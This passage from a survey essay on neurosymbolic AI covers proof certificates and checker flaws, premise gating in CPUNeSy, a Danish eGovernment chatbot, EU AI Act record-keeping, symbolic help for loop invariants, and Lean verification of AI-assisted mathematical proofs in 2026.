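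A SAT solver chooses which variable to try next by rules of thumb, and the proof certificate does not record the reasons for those choices. A neural network could make the choices instead, and the same checker would still work. A paired system could therefore give an auditor its derivation in a format like LRAT and keep the model's commentary in a separate file.

Some operators will not want to share even the derivation. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification* notes that a proof may reveal the heuristics that give a commercial solver its advantage. A zero-knowledge proof can convince a checker that a valid derivation exists without revealing it, but this can take a lot of memory. A system called ZKUNSAT certified 220 of 510 proofs from problems in a 2002 competition and ran out of memory, at 32 GB, on the other 290.

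A small checker can also be wrong. Philipp found flaws in three widely used checkers that let them accept "proofs" that satisfiable formulas were unsatisfiable. One accepts a final step with no hints. Another reads numbers with a leading zero in base eight, so it takes −010 to mean −8. Given the formula "x₈ and not x₁₀", with "not x₁₀" written as −010, it reads "x₈ and not x₈", which is a contradiction.

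Philipp's own system, in which AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, has two separately written checkers for most certificate formats. It certified all 3,726 answers that an automated solver gave while verifying 20 Rust programs. The checking took about as long as the verification, 1,345 seconds against 1,405. Users must still trust the compilers and proof kernels, the programs that read the input, the specifications, and the code that prints the verdict. When someone swapped two exit commands in an early version of one checker, it still passed verification but printed "verified" for every proof it rejected.

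In the input language of these solvers, a script can add an assumption and later withdraw it. In the most instructive failure, a solver called Sundance ignored the withdrawal, answered "unsatisfiable" and produced a certificate. Philipp's verified checker accepted it because the proof was valid for the problem Sundance had read, which still included the withdrawn assumption. An auditor therefore has to build the starting state from the user's original question rather than take it from the solver.

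### Controlling what a model may write as a premise

A SAT user supplies the formula, so its clauses are taken as true. When a language model extracts the premises from a contract or a medical note, it may misread the text, and every later step can still be valid. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to address this problem by controlling which of the model's statements may enter the symbolic state.

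One of their test cases comes from Chinese contract law. Chen and Zhou have signed a subscription form that commits them to a full service contract within 30 days. When the time is up, Chen backs out for no good reason. The question is whether Zhou is entitled to damages because Chen broke a preliminary contract. The model reads the story and proposes four facts:

1. There is a subscription form.
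2. It contains an agreement to conclude a contract in future.
3. Its parties and subject are determinable.
4. Chen refuses to conclude the main contract.

A solver then applies three fixed rules. Under the first, facts 1 to 3 make the form a preliminary contract. Under the second, that conclusion and fact 4 mean Chen has breached a duty to conclude the contract. Under the third, these two conclusions entitle Zhou to claim.

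Every fact, rule and conclusion must pass a "certificate gate". For facts and rules taken from a text (source mode), the gate rejects any that are malformed or that the cited source does not support, and stores the evidence for the rest. It also leaves out of the working set anything that the other facts and rules already imply. For conclusions (derived mode), the gate requires a complete, non-circular derivation within a fixed length limit and checks each step against the current premises. If a source turns out to be wrong, the system deletes it and every stored conclusion that depended on it.

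The model may propose a fact only if no rule could derive it. For example, it may propose that Chen refuses to conclude the main contract, but not that the form is a preliminary contract or that Zhou may claim damages. Li and colleagues prove that, under this restriction, every conclusion that a rule could derive must involve at least one rule application, whatever the model proposes. The restriction would also stop a model from giving the syllogism prover its own hypothesis as a premise.

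The system also has the model read each question twice, in separate calls, and abstains unless both readings lead to the same answer.

In the legal runs, the ban was only an instruction in the prompt. The model obeyed it, but the solver would have accepted any fact it could parse. Li and colleagues later tested a real barrier offline by adding the desired conclusion to the facts of 120 questions whose correct answer was "no". The barrier rejected the added conclusion all 120 times, while the solver without the barrier accepted it every time.

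The records are also incomplete. Some of the experiments did not save a full certificate for each answer, and the derivation for Chen and Zhou is a reconstruction from the stored facts. The records also don't consistently include when the calls took place or which revision of a model answered them. An auditor of these runs would often lack part of the last two items in the table of required records. Ordinary engineering can fix these gaps, but an auditor can't use the certificates a design produces unless they are saved.

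### What execution adds and what the checks add

CPUNeSy changes several things at once, so Li and colleagues measured them separately. The table shows the share of all questions each arrangement answered correctly, counting abstentions as errors. "Model alone" is the better of two methods, step-by-step reasoning and reasoning with relevant source text.

| Test and model | Model alone | Solver, one reading | Solver, two readings and checks | Share answered with checks |
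|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, K3 | 87.9% | 98.8% | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| Mathematics (Isabelle), K3 | 55.0% | 96.5% | 95.5% | 98.0% |
| Mathematics (Lean), Seed | 51.0% | 94.0% | 92.5% | 98.5% |
| Mathematics (Lean), DeepSeek | 51.5% | 83.5% | 79.0% | 89.5% |
| Medicine, Seed | 76.2% | 78.7% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| Medicine, DeepSeek | 85.5% | 74.9% | 63.5% | 66.6% |

The legal test has 240 questions that need two to four steps. In half of them, a middle link in the chain is missing, so the right answer is "no". K3 alone, given the source text, answered 75.8% of these correctly. The solver answered 99.2% correctly because it cannot skip a step.

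In the mathematical tests, the task is to determine whether one theorem depends on others through a chain of recorded lemmas. The models alone scored close to chance, and a larger reasoning budget raised K3's score only to 60.5%. But the solver follows a dependency graph already extracted from a proof library and does not search for proofs, so the gains from using it are little evidence of an ability to prove new theorems.

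The medical test, MedCalc-Bench Verified, has 1,100 questions in which a model extracts values from a patient's notes and one of 55 calculators computes the result. The calculators are always right when given the right values, so every wrong answer comes from misreading the notes. Execution raised Seed's score by 2.5 points. For DeepSeek, the solver scored 10.6 points lower than the model alone, largely because it abstained on 188 questions.

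The second reading and the checks are meant to turn wrong answers into abstentions. They lowered the score in every row, as expected, because an abstention counts as an error. On the legal test, they removed the one-reading solver's two wrong answers and added six abstentions, using twice as many tokens. None of the remaining 233 answers was wrong, although that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.3%. On the medical test with DeepSeek, wrong answers fell from 88 to 35 and abstentions rose from 188 to 367.

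These comparisons mix the effect of a second reading with the effect of checking sources. Li and colleagues separated the two effects on ContractNLI, where the system decides whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. They kept both readings fixed and added one step, in which a language model compares the contract with each fact used.

| Model and policy | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
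|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, two readings agree | 1,533 | 252 | 306 |
| DeepSeek, with source check | 1,482 | 189 | 420 |
| Seed, two readings agree | 858 | 128 | 51 |
| Seed, with source check | 844 | 120 | 73 |

The source check withheld 63 wrong answers and 51 correct ones for DeepSeek, and 8 wrong answers and 14 correct ones for Seed. Ignoring the extra computation, the check is worth using with DeepSeek if a wrong answer is more than 1.8 times as bad as an abstention, and with Seed if it is more than 2.75 times as bad.

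About one in eight certified answers on this test was wrong (12.0% with DeepSeek and 12.8% with Seed). These figures exclude answers of "neither", which get no certificate. The errors are consistent with the system's soundness theorem, which assumes that the source checker never accepts an unsupported fact. Li and colleagues say they have not established this for their natural-language checkers. The certificate guarantees that the conclusion follows from the accepted facts, but those facts are only as reliable as the language model that checked them.

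Operators who don't want abstentions can send the withheld questions back to the model alone. On the medical test, this raised the share of correct answers to 90.1% for Seed and 90.4% for DeepSeek, the highest of any arrangement tested. But only about 80% of these fallback answers were right, compared with 93% and 95% of the checked ones, so the record has to show whether the user received a checked answer or a fallback.

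### Errors that every reading repeats

Two readings help only if they fail in different places. If a clause in a contract misleads a model, the model may misread it the same way every time, and both readings will then agree on the same false fact. Li and colleagues express this as a bound on the probability err(k) of giving a wrong answer when the system makes k readings and answers only if more than half of them agree:

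β(1 − e^(−2k(1/2 − σ)²)) ≤ err(k) ≤ β + e^(−2kδ²)

Here β is the share of questions on which the readings tend towards the same wrong answer. On those questions, each reading gives that answer with probability at least 1 − σ, where σ < 1/2. On all other questions, each reading is right with probability at least 1/2 + δ. Within each group of questions, the readings are otherwise independent.

Both exponential terms shrink towards zero as k grows, so both bounds approach β. Suppose that β is 5%, σ is 0.1 and δ is 0.3. With 50 readings, both bounds are about 5%, so the extra readings have removed the random slips but not the shared errors. With two readings, the bounds are 2.4% and 75%, a range too wide to be useful. Two readings are also too few to estimate β, so the operator cannot tell how large the remaining error is.

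The differences between models on the legal test fit this account. K3's two readings never agreed on a wrong answer, but DeepSeek's did on 36 of the 240 questions, and those of Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, did on 27. With both DeepSeek and Qwen, the full system scored 7.9 points lower than the better method without a solver.

The same problem affects checks on software. Philipp's reviewing agents worked separately, but nearly all of them used the same model, Claude Opus 5.5. Philipp acknowledges that working separately does not make their errors independent, and suggests using a second model family for one member of each pair. The proofs are less exposed to shared errors because different proof programs check the two versions. By the same reasoning, an auditor who checks premises by rerunning the operator's model may repeat the operator's mistake. It would be better to use a different model,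 and better still to consult an official register or the person who wrote the document.

### A value of the right type

Public services pose the same problem on a smaller scale, one answer at a time. Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment*, built a prototype chatbot for an 11-page Danish guideline on contact with people who had Covid-19, and are working on another for disability grants. A legal expert encodes the guideline as a graph of activities and rules, with conditions such as "the agency must set a deadline after asking for more information". The conversation then runs as follows:

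1. The rule engine determines which questions the rules now require, and the chatbot asks one.
2. The user picks an option or answers in ordinary language.
3. A language model turns a free-text answer into a value, such as "yes", "no" or a date. It may also infer answers to other open questions.
4. The system checks that the value has the right type, and the engine updates the state.

In the paper's example, the question is "Do you live with the infected?" and the user types "No way, it is my neighbor". The model correctly records "no". If it recorded "yes", the engine would accept that too, because "yes" is a permitted answer. It would then apply the rules for people who share a household, without skipping an obligation or taking an illegal step, but still give the wrong advice. Chalkidis and colleagues state that the engine cannot reject a value of the right type that the model has wrongly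 inferred. The language service also returns no confidence score, so the system cannot set doubtful readings aside.

This differs from the checks in Nightjar, where the handler controls which variables a model may change. Here the model may supply the value, but the value is factually wrong.

The prototype leaves this problem to the user. It prints its interpretation under each answer, with a pencil icon for corrections. If the model infers an answer to a question the chatbot has not yet asked, the user has to confirm it before the engine receives it. A direct answer goes to the engine without this confirmation, so the user has to notice any misreading unprompted.

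The rule engine produces an ordered log of the run that an auditor could replay. In the published algorithm, though, the conversation history records each question and its final value but not the user's own words. A "no" in that history looks the same whether the user typed "No way, it is my neighbor" or "We share a flat". An auditor can check the model's interpretation only if the record includes the original sentence, the model's reading of it, and any correction.

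### Whether people notice the errors

A design that depends on users to correct misreadings needs evidence that they do. Chalkidis and colleagues have not yet tested this. They plan to have case workers review synthetic cases, because privacy law keeps them from using real conversations. One of their measures will be how faithfully the system interprets what users tell it. They also warn that case workers may come to rely on a capable assistant and lose the skill to question it.

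How hard the mistake is to spot probably depends on who is checking. The person who typed the answer knows whether the infected neighbour lives in the same home, and needs to read only one word to spot it. A case worker who sees the value later knows only what is in the file. An auditor with a long derivation has the hardest job, because every step is valid and the one false premise looks like all the others.

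A practical way to measure whether a trace can be audited is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer finds. Philipp did this with automated tests for a program that reads solver input, which no human had reviewed. Of 18 deliberate faults, 15 got past the AI agents' original tests, including one that read "greater than" as "greater than or equal to". After the agents added 101 tests, the tests caught all 18. The same experiment could be run with people by changing a few premises in a batch of traces and recording how many of the changes reviewers find and how long they take.

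The task reviewers are given may matter as much as who they are. One of Philipp's specifications went through six reviews by separate AI agents before he accepted it, and it failed four of them, although the automated validator had reported complete success in every round. The reviewers found the faults by constructing counterexamples, which is harder than reading a trace and deciding whether it looks right.

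### The legal duty to keep logs

European Union law will require some of these records. Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it reaches the market, and monitoring its operation in use. An assistant that helped a public authority decide who receives a disability grant would probably be high-risk, because the Act lists assessing eligibility for public benefits as a high-risk use.

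The duty does not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 12 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as machinery. Once it applies, organisations that use a high-risk system will have to keep its logs for at least six months under Article 26(6), according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*.

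The Act is much less specific than the table of records an auditor needs. The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* notes that it gives no specific guidance on which data to log. *Article 12* sets minimum log contents only for the systems in point 1(a) of Annex III, which identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Technical standards may add detail for other systems, but most are unfinished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

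Article 12 requires traceability but does not mention replay. An operator might therefore comply by logging only inputs, outputs and times, which would not let anyone reconstruct a derivation or check a premise. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues, however, that such logs are not enough for compliance when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. If so, the Danish chatbot's log would also have to show whether the user saw the model's interpretation and had a chance to correct it.

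## How much the symbolic side adds as neural models improve

A derivation that an auditor can replay takes computing time and engineering work. To judge whether it is worth producing when the neural model is already strong, we need to know a system's coverage (the share of questions it answers), its accuracy on those questions, and what kind of error remains.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. The user has 100 wrong answers and cannot tell which they are. A perfect checker would withhold those 100, so coverage would fall to 90% and accuracy would rise to 100%. If a better model gets 999 right, the checker catches only one mistake. When each check costs c, and a wrong answer costs L more than no answer, checking pays if

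pL > c

where p is the model's error rate. As p falls from 10% to 0.1%, the smallest L that justifies a check rises from 10c to 1,000c. Better models therefore weaken the case for checking a throwaway script much more than the case for checking an aircraft's control software.

A symbolic program can also help find answers, for example by supplying partial results. This raises coverage, but the benefit disappears if the model can find the same answers unaided.

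### Symbolic help in finding loop invariants

*Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) measures how much symbolic help adds when the checker stays the same. Their system, VeriBMC, looks for loop invariants in C programs, and ESBMC, an established verifier, checks every candidate invariant.

In one example, x starts at 1 and y can start at any value. While x is at most 10, the loop sets y to 10 − x and then adds 1 to x. The task is to prove that y is less than 10 at the end.

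1. ESBMC tries to verify the program by itself and fails.
2. A symbolic routine lists up to 60 simple comparisons, and ESBMC tests each one. It proves x ≥ 1 and x ≥ 0, which are too weak to settle the question.
3. A language model receives the lists of proved and disproved comparisons. It proposes "y = 0, and either x = 1 or x + y = 11".
4. ESBMC rejects this, because y need not start at 0. VeriBMC splits the proposal at "and", and ESBMC disproves the first part but proves the second.
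5. The loop ends when x is more than 10. Then x is not 1, so x + y = 11 and y is at most 0, which completes the proof.

The lists are a small shared state that the model can read but only ESBMC's verdicts can change. For comparison, Pirzada and colleagues ran the model without step 2 or the splitting in step 4, so it had to propose a complete invariant. They tested both versions with ordinary prompts and with a method that tries four styles of derivation and continues with the best two. They ran the four resulting strategies with five open-weight models on 520 problems. The arithmetic unavoidably overflows in 21 of the problems, so a system could solve at most 499.

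| Model | Ordinary prompts, no symbolic help | Ordinary prompts, symbolic help | Four styles, no symbolic help | Four styles, symbolic help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 307 | 342 | 275 | 285 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 328 | 352 | 327 | 341 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 380 | 382 | 347 | 349 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 409 | 424 | 414 | 411 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 428 | 431 | 423 | 421 |

Symbolic help let the weakest model, Llama, solve 35 more problems and the strongest, GPT-OSS-120B, solve 3 more. The gain does not shrink steadily as models improve, since GPT-OSS-20B gained 15 and the weaker Qwen2.5-32B only 2. The figures for ordinary prompts with symbolic help are the best of three runs, while the others come from single runs. Averaging the three runs instead cuts Llama's gain to 29 and GPT-OSS-120B's to 1.

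The symbolic routine solved 75 problems before any call to a model. GPT-OSS-120B gained almost nothing from it because the model could work out the same comparisons itself. Without symbolic help, GPT-OSS-120B solved 121 more problems than Llama. No model gained nearly that many from symbolic help.

However, the benchmark left the strongest model little room to improve. All the models and strategies together solved 437 problems, and GPT-OSS-120B solved 428 without help. Harder programs might show a larger benefit. The experiment also doesn't test what happens without a checker, because ESBMC checked every proposal in both versions. CPAchecker, the best purely symbolic verifier in the comparison, solved 282 problems, fewer than the weakest language model did with ESBMC checking its proposals.

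Most of the remaining failures are unsolved problems, which are harmless if the user treats them as unknown. A more serious concern is that each score includes 9 to 14 programs that ESBMC could verify only by assuming integers of unlimited size. Integers on a real computer can overflow, so those proofs do not fully cover the program that will run.

Pirzada and colleagues also found that adding ESBMC's counterexamples to the prompt did not improve the results and often made them worse, especially for small models. They suspect that the longer prompt buried the useful information, which the list of disproved comparisons already contained in a shorter form. Liu and colleagues found that counterexamples helped models infer regular expressions, so the effect evidently depends on the task and on how the system presents the information. A log that grows at every step could also bury useful information.

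### Language models against dedicated tools

*Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) compared language models with specialised symbolic programs on four kinds of program synthesis. GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much smaller open-weight model, kept trying until a verifier accepted its answer or time ran out. The limit was 15 minutes for recursive functions and 10 minutes for the rest.

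| Task | Problems | Symbolic tool | GPT-5 | Qwen | Solved by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers that react to inputs | 433 | 396 (ltlsynt) | 229 | 50 | 401 |
| Functions that satisfy a formula | 148 | 137 (cvc5) | 143 | 96 | 147 |
| Missing parts of distributed protocols | 171 | 140 (PolySemist) | 136 | 102 | 157 |
| Recursive functions | 42 | 41 (Cataclyst) | 41 | 39 | 42 |

(A separate checker confirmed 354 of ltlsynt's 396 controllers and ran out of time on the other 42.)

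The symbolic tools were also faster than GPT-5, even though they ran on much cheaper hardware. On the problems each solved, ltlsynt averaged 4.6 seconds, compared with 107 for GPT-5. For functions that satisfy a formula, cvc5 averaged 1.8 seconds and GPT-5 averaged 28.7. The gap was small for recursive functions, where Cataclyst averaged 39 seconds and GPT-5 averaged 48. Qwen was the fastest on those, at 9 seconds.

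GPT-5's low score on controllers is partly due to the test conditions. When it had to write its answers in AIGER, a low-level circuit format, it solved only 150. In the more readable format behind the table's figure, it failed on 204 problems:

- 72 answers exceeded the token limit.
- 51 had syntax errors.
- 41 were too slow to check.
- 40 were shown to violate the specification.

A second attempt with the error message would probably have fixed many of the syntax errors. GPT-5 is also an old model by now, so these solve rates are weak evidence about current models. The symbolic tools will probably keep their speed advantage for longer.

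A simple filter could save work on Qwen's repeated attempts. The model's prompt never changed and contained no feedback. On one recursive function, its 516 replies were all wrong and contained only two different programs.

In every domain, the tools and models together solved more problems than any one of them did alone. For distributed protocols, the two language models solved 17 problems that PolySemist could not. These results support running both kinds of solver on a problem, as NeuroSynt does, but they are not evidence for sharing state, because the solvers in this experiment shared none.

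### The case for integration

*Position* argues for symbolic integration when three conditions hold: the constraints are strict and someone can write them down, checking a solution takes little computation compared with finding one, and violations have serious consequences. Its central point is that accuracy is an average, while a user needs to know whether a particular answer is right. Even if a model is 99.9% accurate, it takes a checker to identify the one answer in a thousand that is wrong.

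*Position* uses Sudoku as its main example. SATNet, a neural network trained on the puzzle, solved 98.3% of test puzzles that resembled its training data, which had 31 to 42 digits filled in, but only 3.2% of puzzles with 17 to 34 digits filled in. AKOrN, the best neural solver in the comparison, solved 89.5% of the harder puzzles after generating 4,096 candidates for each. The paper proposes returning the network's answer if it passes a check and calling a symbolic solver otherwise, which brings the violation rate to zero. According to the paper, a purely neural system would refute its thesis by achieving a violation rate below 1% on unfamiliar puzzles, under a test plan registered in advance.

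Sudoku strongly supports using a checker but gives little reason to combine it with a network. A symbolic solver called Tdoku takes about 42 microseconds on the hardest puzzles, while the network takes about 10 milliseconds, so it is faster to send everything to the solver if the puzzle is already in digits. A network is useful for reading a photograph of the puzzle, or in fields such as theorem proving where no symbolic solver can search the whole space.

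*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for close coupling. It rates systems on reasoning, assurances (guarantees that the system meets its requirements), interfacing (how well people and the system can exchange knowledge) and learning. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaProof, a network chooses moves or proof steps inside a symbolic structure that permits only legal ones. The paper calls this tight integration "the core inventive step" behind these systems' performance. When a language model only calls tools, by contrast, an early mistake in choosing a tool or reading its result can spread to later steps.

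This matches Bembenek's reasons for controlling every transition, but the evidence comes from the success of whole systems, which also had specialised training and a great deal of computing power. Chiatti and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the four dimensions only qualitatively. Google DeepMind's work on the Erdős problems suggests the opposite, since the plain loop eventually solved the same nine problems as the enhanced version, though at greater cost.

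*The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) makes a broader argument. A valid inference stays valid if its symbols are consistently replaced, but language models have often failed on slight variations of familiar problems. Belle and Marcus infer that a reliable system needs a separate logical solver. They consider neurosymbolic methods probably necessary for progress, but not sufficient. The failures they cite come from models of 2025 and earlier, so their claim about what networks cannot do now holds up poorly in mathematics. Their point about guarantees still holds, because a higher average score does not ensure that any individual answer is correct.

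### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against hand-built symbolic parts is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* recounts his argument that researchers have repeatedly built human insights into their systems, and that methods based on search, learning and more computing power have then overtaken them. Chess programs are a standard example. In 2025 Sutton said the lesson still applied, and that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

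VeriBMC's designers chose which comparisons the symbolic routine should list, and GPT-OSS-120B made that routine nearly redundant, which fits this lesson well. But nothing in the experiment made the verifier, ESBMC, redundant. A better learner can replace a list of promising guesses, which encodes somebody's idea of how to solve the problem, but improving the learner does not change what counts as a solution, which is what a verifier encodes.

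Search is also one of the two methods Sutton favours, and it needs a definition of a legal step. Stockfish, the strongest chess program according to the same article, combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of permitted moves. The rules in that tree define which moves are legal, without a human theory of good play. Lean's kernel likewise contains the rules of inference but no advice on how to prove a theorem.

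Human knowledge can still help where training data are scarce. The AI researcher Jiayuan Mao told the magazine that a purely neural system needed 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on questions about how objects in a scene relate to one another, while a system that used a symbolic program for the relational reasoning needed only a tenth as many. Narcissus's advantage likewise came in small programming languages that models handle poorly.

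Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has a different objection, calling neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn. One reason to think so is that a network learns through many small adjustments to its weights, each based on how a slight change would affect the error. A rule either applies or it doesn't, so a slight change usually has no effect. Scallop avoids this problem by attaching probabilities to facts. The objection does not apply to Bembenek's text-based design, in which the model is fully trained before it is combined with the rules. It would matter if he trained a network's internal state together with the symbolic steps.

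### Machine-checked mathematics in late 2026

In the second half of 2026, general-purpose models helped settle some of the most famous problems in mathematics, and Lean, a symbolic program, checked many of the proofs. This record supports both sides of the debate. The models had no hand-built knowledge of number theory or fluid flow, but mathematicians accepted the results quickly because Lean had verified them.

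On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers established within a day that:

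- the formal statement of the hypothesis is the one experts had already vetted in Mathlib, Lean's main library;
- the code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed;
- the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent tools;
- several separately written checkers accept the proof.

Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, assuming set theory is sound. The checkers worked from an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them. This very high reliability does not depend on how Alpöge and Claude found the proof.

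It also doesn't show which coupling helped them find the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. No explanatory paper accompanied the code. On the same day, a Stanford mathematician posted another author's draft, written without AI, that claimed to prove a generalised version of the hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft.

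Other results show Lean arriving at different points in the work:

- In August, Claude found a new result about the zeta function, the function at the centre of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic describes how two mathematicians then examined the finding while Claude and another employee wrote a Lean version.
- Also in August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, along with Lean formalisations. An internal general-purpose model found them for less than $2,000 each, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports.
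- In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions, and formulated its results fully in Lean. The blog Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) adds that Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the same problem, held back one of his own results because Lean had not finished verifying it.

In the zeta-function result, the checker was clearly used at the end. But Anthropic also reports that Claude formalised many of its recent results while still proving them, and that it appears to use the partial Lean proofs to test its hypotheses, much as it uses numerical simulations. Anthropic thinks this helps Claude find new results, though it bases this on observing its own model and gives no comparison with work done without Lean.

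The best evidence for keeping an evaluator present throughout is Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which turned a known proof into Lean code. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses. Their first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The work succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab that stores theorem statements in a dependency graph linked by Lean proofs (DAPLab, 2026).

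Each statement in Prove2Me also has a plain-language description that agents can search. The platform therefore resembles a large-scale paired state, with a formal part governed by Lean and a readable part that helps agents choose what to do next. However, it updates after each theorem rather than after every rule application. The move also brought faster compilation and better search, so we cannot tell how much of the success came from the shared graph.

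This record favours letting a model run Lean at any point, then strictly checking the final result. It gives little support for making an evaluator control every step. It is also a record of successes. Willison points out that OpenAI did not say how many problems it spent $2,000 on without finding a solution, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share of the attempted problems was solved.

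### Changing only the coupling

A decisive experiment would use the same model, the same rules and the same budget, and would vary only how the model and the evaluator work together:

- **End only:** the model writes a complete solution, and the evaluator then replies.
- **On demand:** the model can run the evaluator on any part of its work at any time.
- **Every step, without a log:** the evaluator lists the legal next steps, and the model sees the current state and picks one.
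- **Every step, with a log:** the model also sees a text that grows with each step, as in Bembenek's design.

Comparing the last two versions would measure what the log adds. Comparing either with the on-demand version would show whether controlling every step helps or merely slows the model down. The budget should include failed attempts and the evaluator's computing time. The problems should be new, so the model cannot have seen the solutions, and hard enough that the end-only version solves about half. Each version also needs several runs, since Llama's score in VeriBMC varied by 10 problems between identical runs.

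Several experiments come close to testing parts of this. In Chain of Code, alternating line by line between the Python interpreter and the language model scored only slightly higher than handing the whole program to the model, but few of the tasks needed alternation.

*AutoformBench* (2026) tests whether models can write advanced mathematics in Lean. With all their tools, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 36 and 45 of 72 problems. Without any means of running Lean, but with the rest of the agent intact, Gemini solved 1 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 4. Even strong models evidently need feedback from the evaluator for this task. But the answers have to compile, so a model that cannot test its code fails a problem if it gets a single name wrong. The experiment does not show how often the feedback should come, because it only compares feedback with no feedback.

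*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) tested versions of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 competition problems. Adding memory and search tools reduced errors in names by 53% and syntax errors by 26%, which left the agent more time for the goals still open in the proof. The paper describes those open goals as the most informative feedback. The agent can also put a placeholder at any point in a proof to see what remains to be proved there, so it can inspect the evaluator's state without working through every step under the evaluator's control.

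*Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) has the closest comparison of couplings. In it, a model tries to improve known mathematical bounds. The full system is an agent with tools. A simpler version makes one model call, compiles the result, and passes the compiler output to the next call. The simplest makes independent attempts without feedback and keeps the best. Progress fell with each simplification.

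On one problem, the simpler loop did propose the full system's most important change, but every failed compilation used up a whole model call, and the loop completed the change only at the end of its budget. On another problem, a bound for Korenblum's constant in complex analysis, tripling the budget raised the loop's result only from 0.35648 to 0.35653, still below the full system's. This is reasonable evidence that a model benefits from running the evaluator while it works, but the full system also had other tools, so the coupling was not the only difference.

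None of these experiments includes a log that grows with every rule application, so it is still untested whether such a log improves a strong model's choices.
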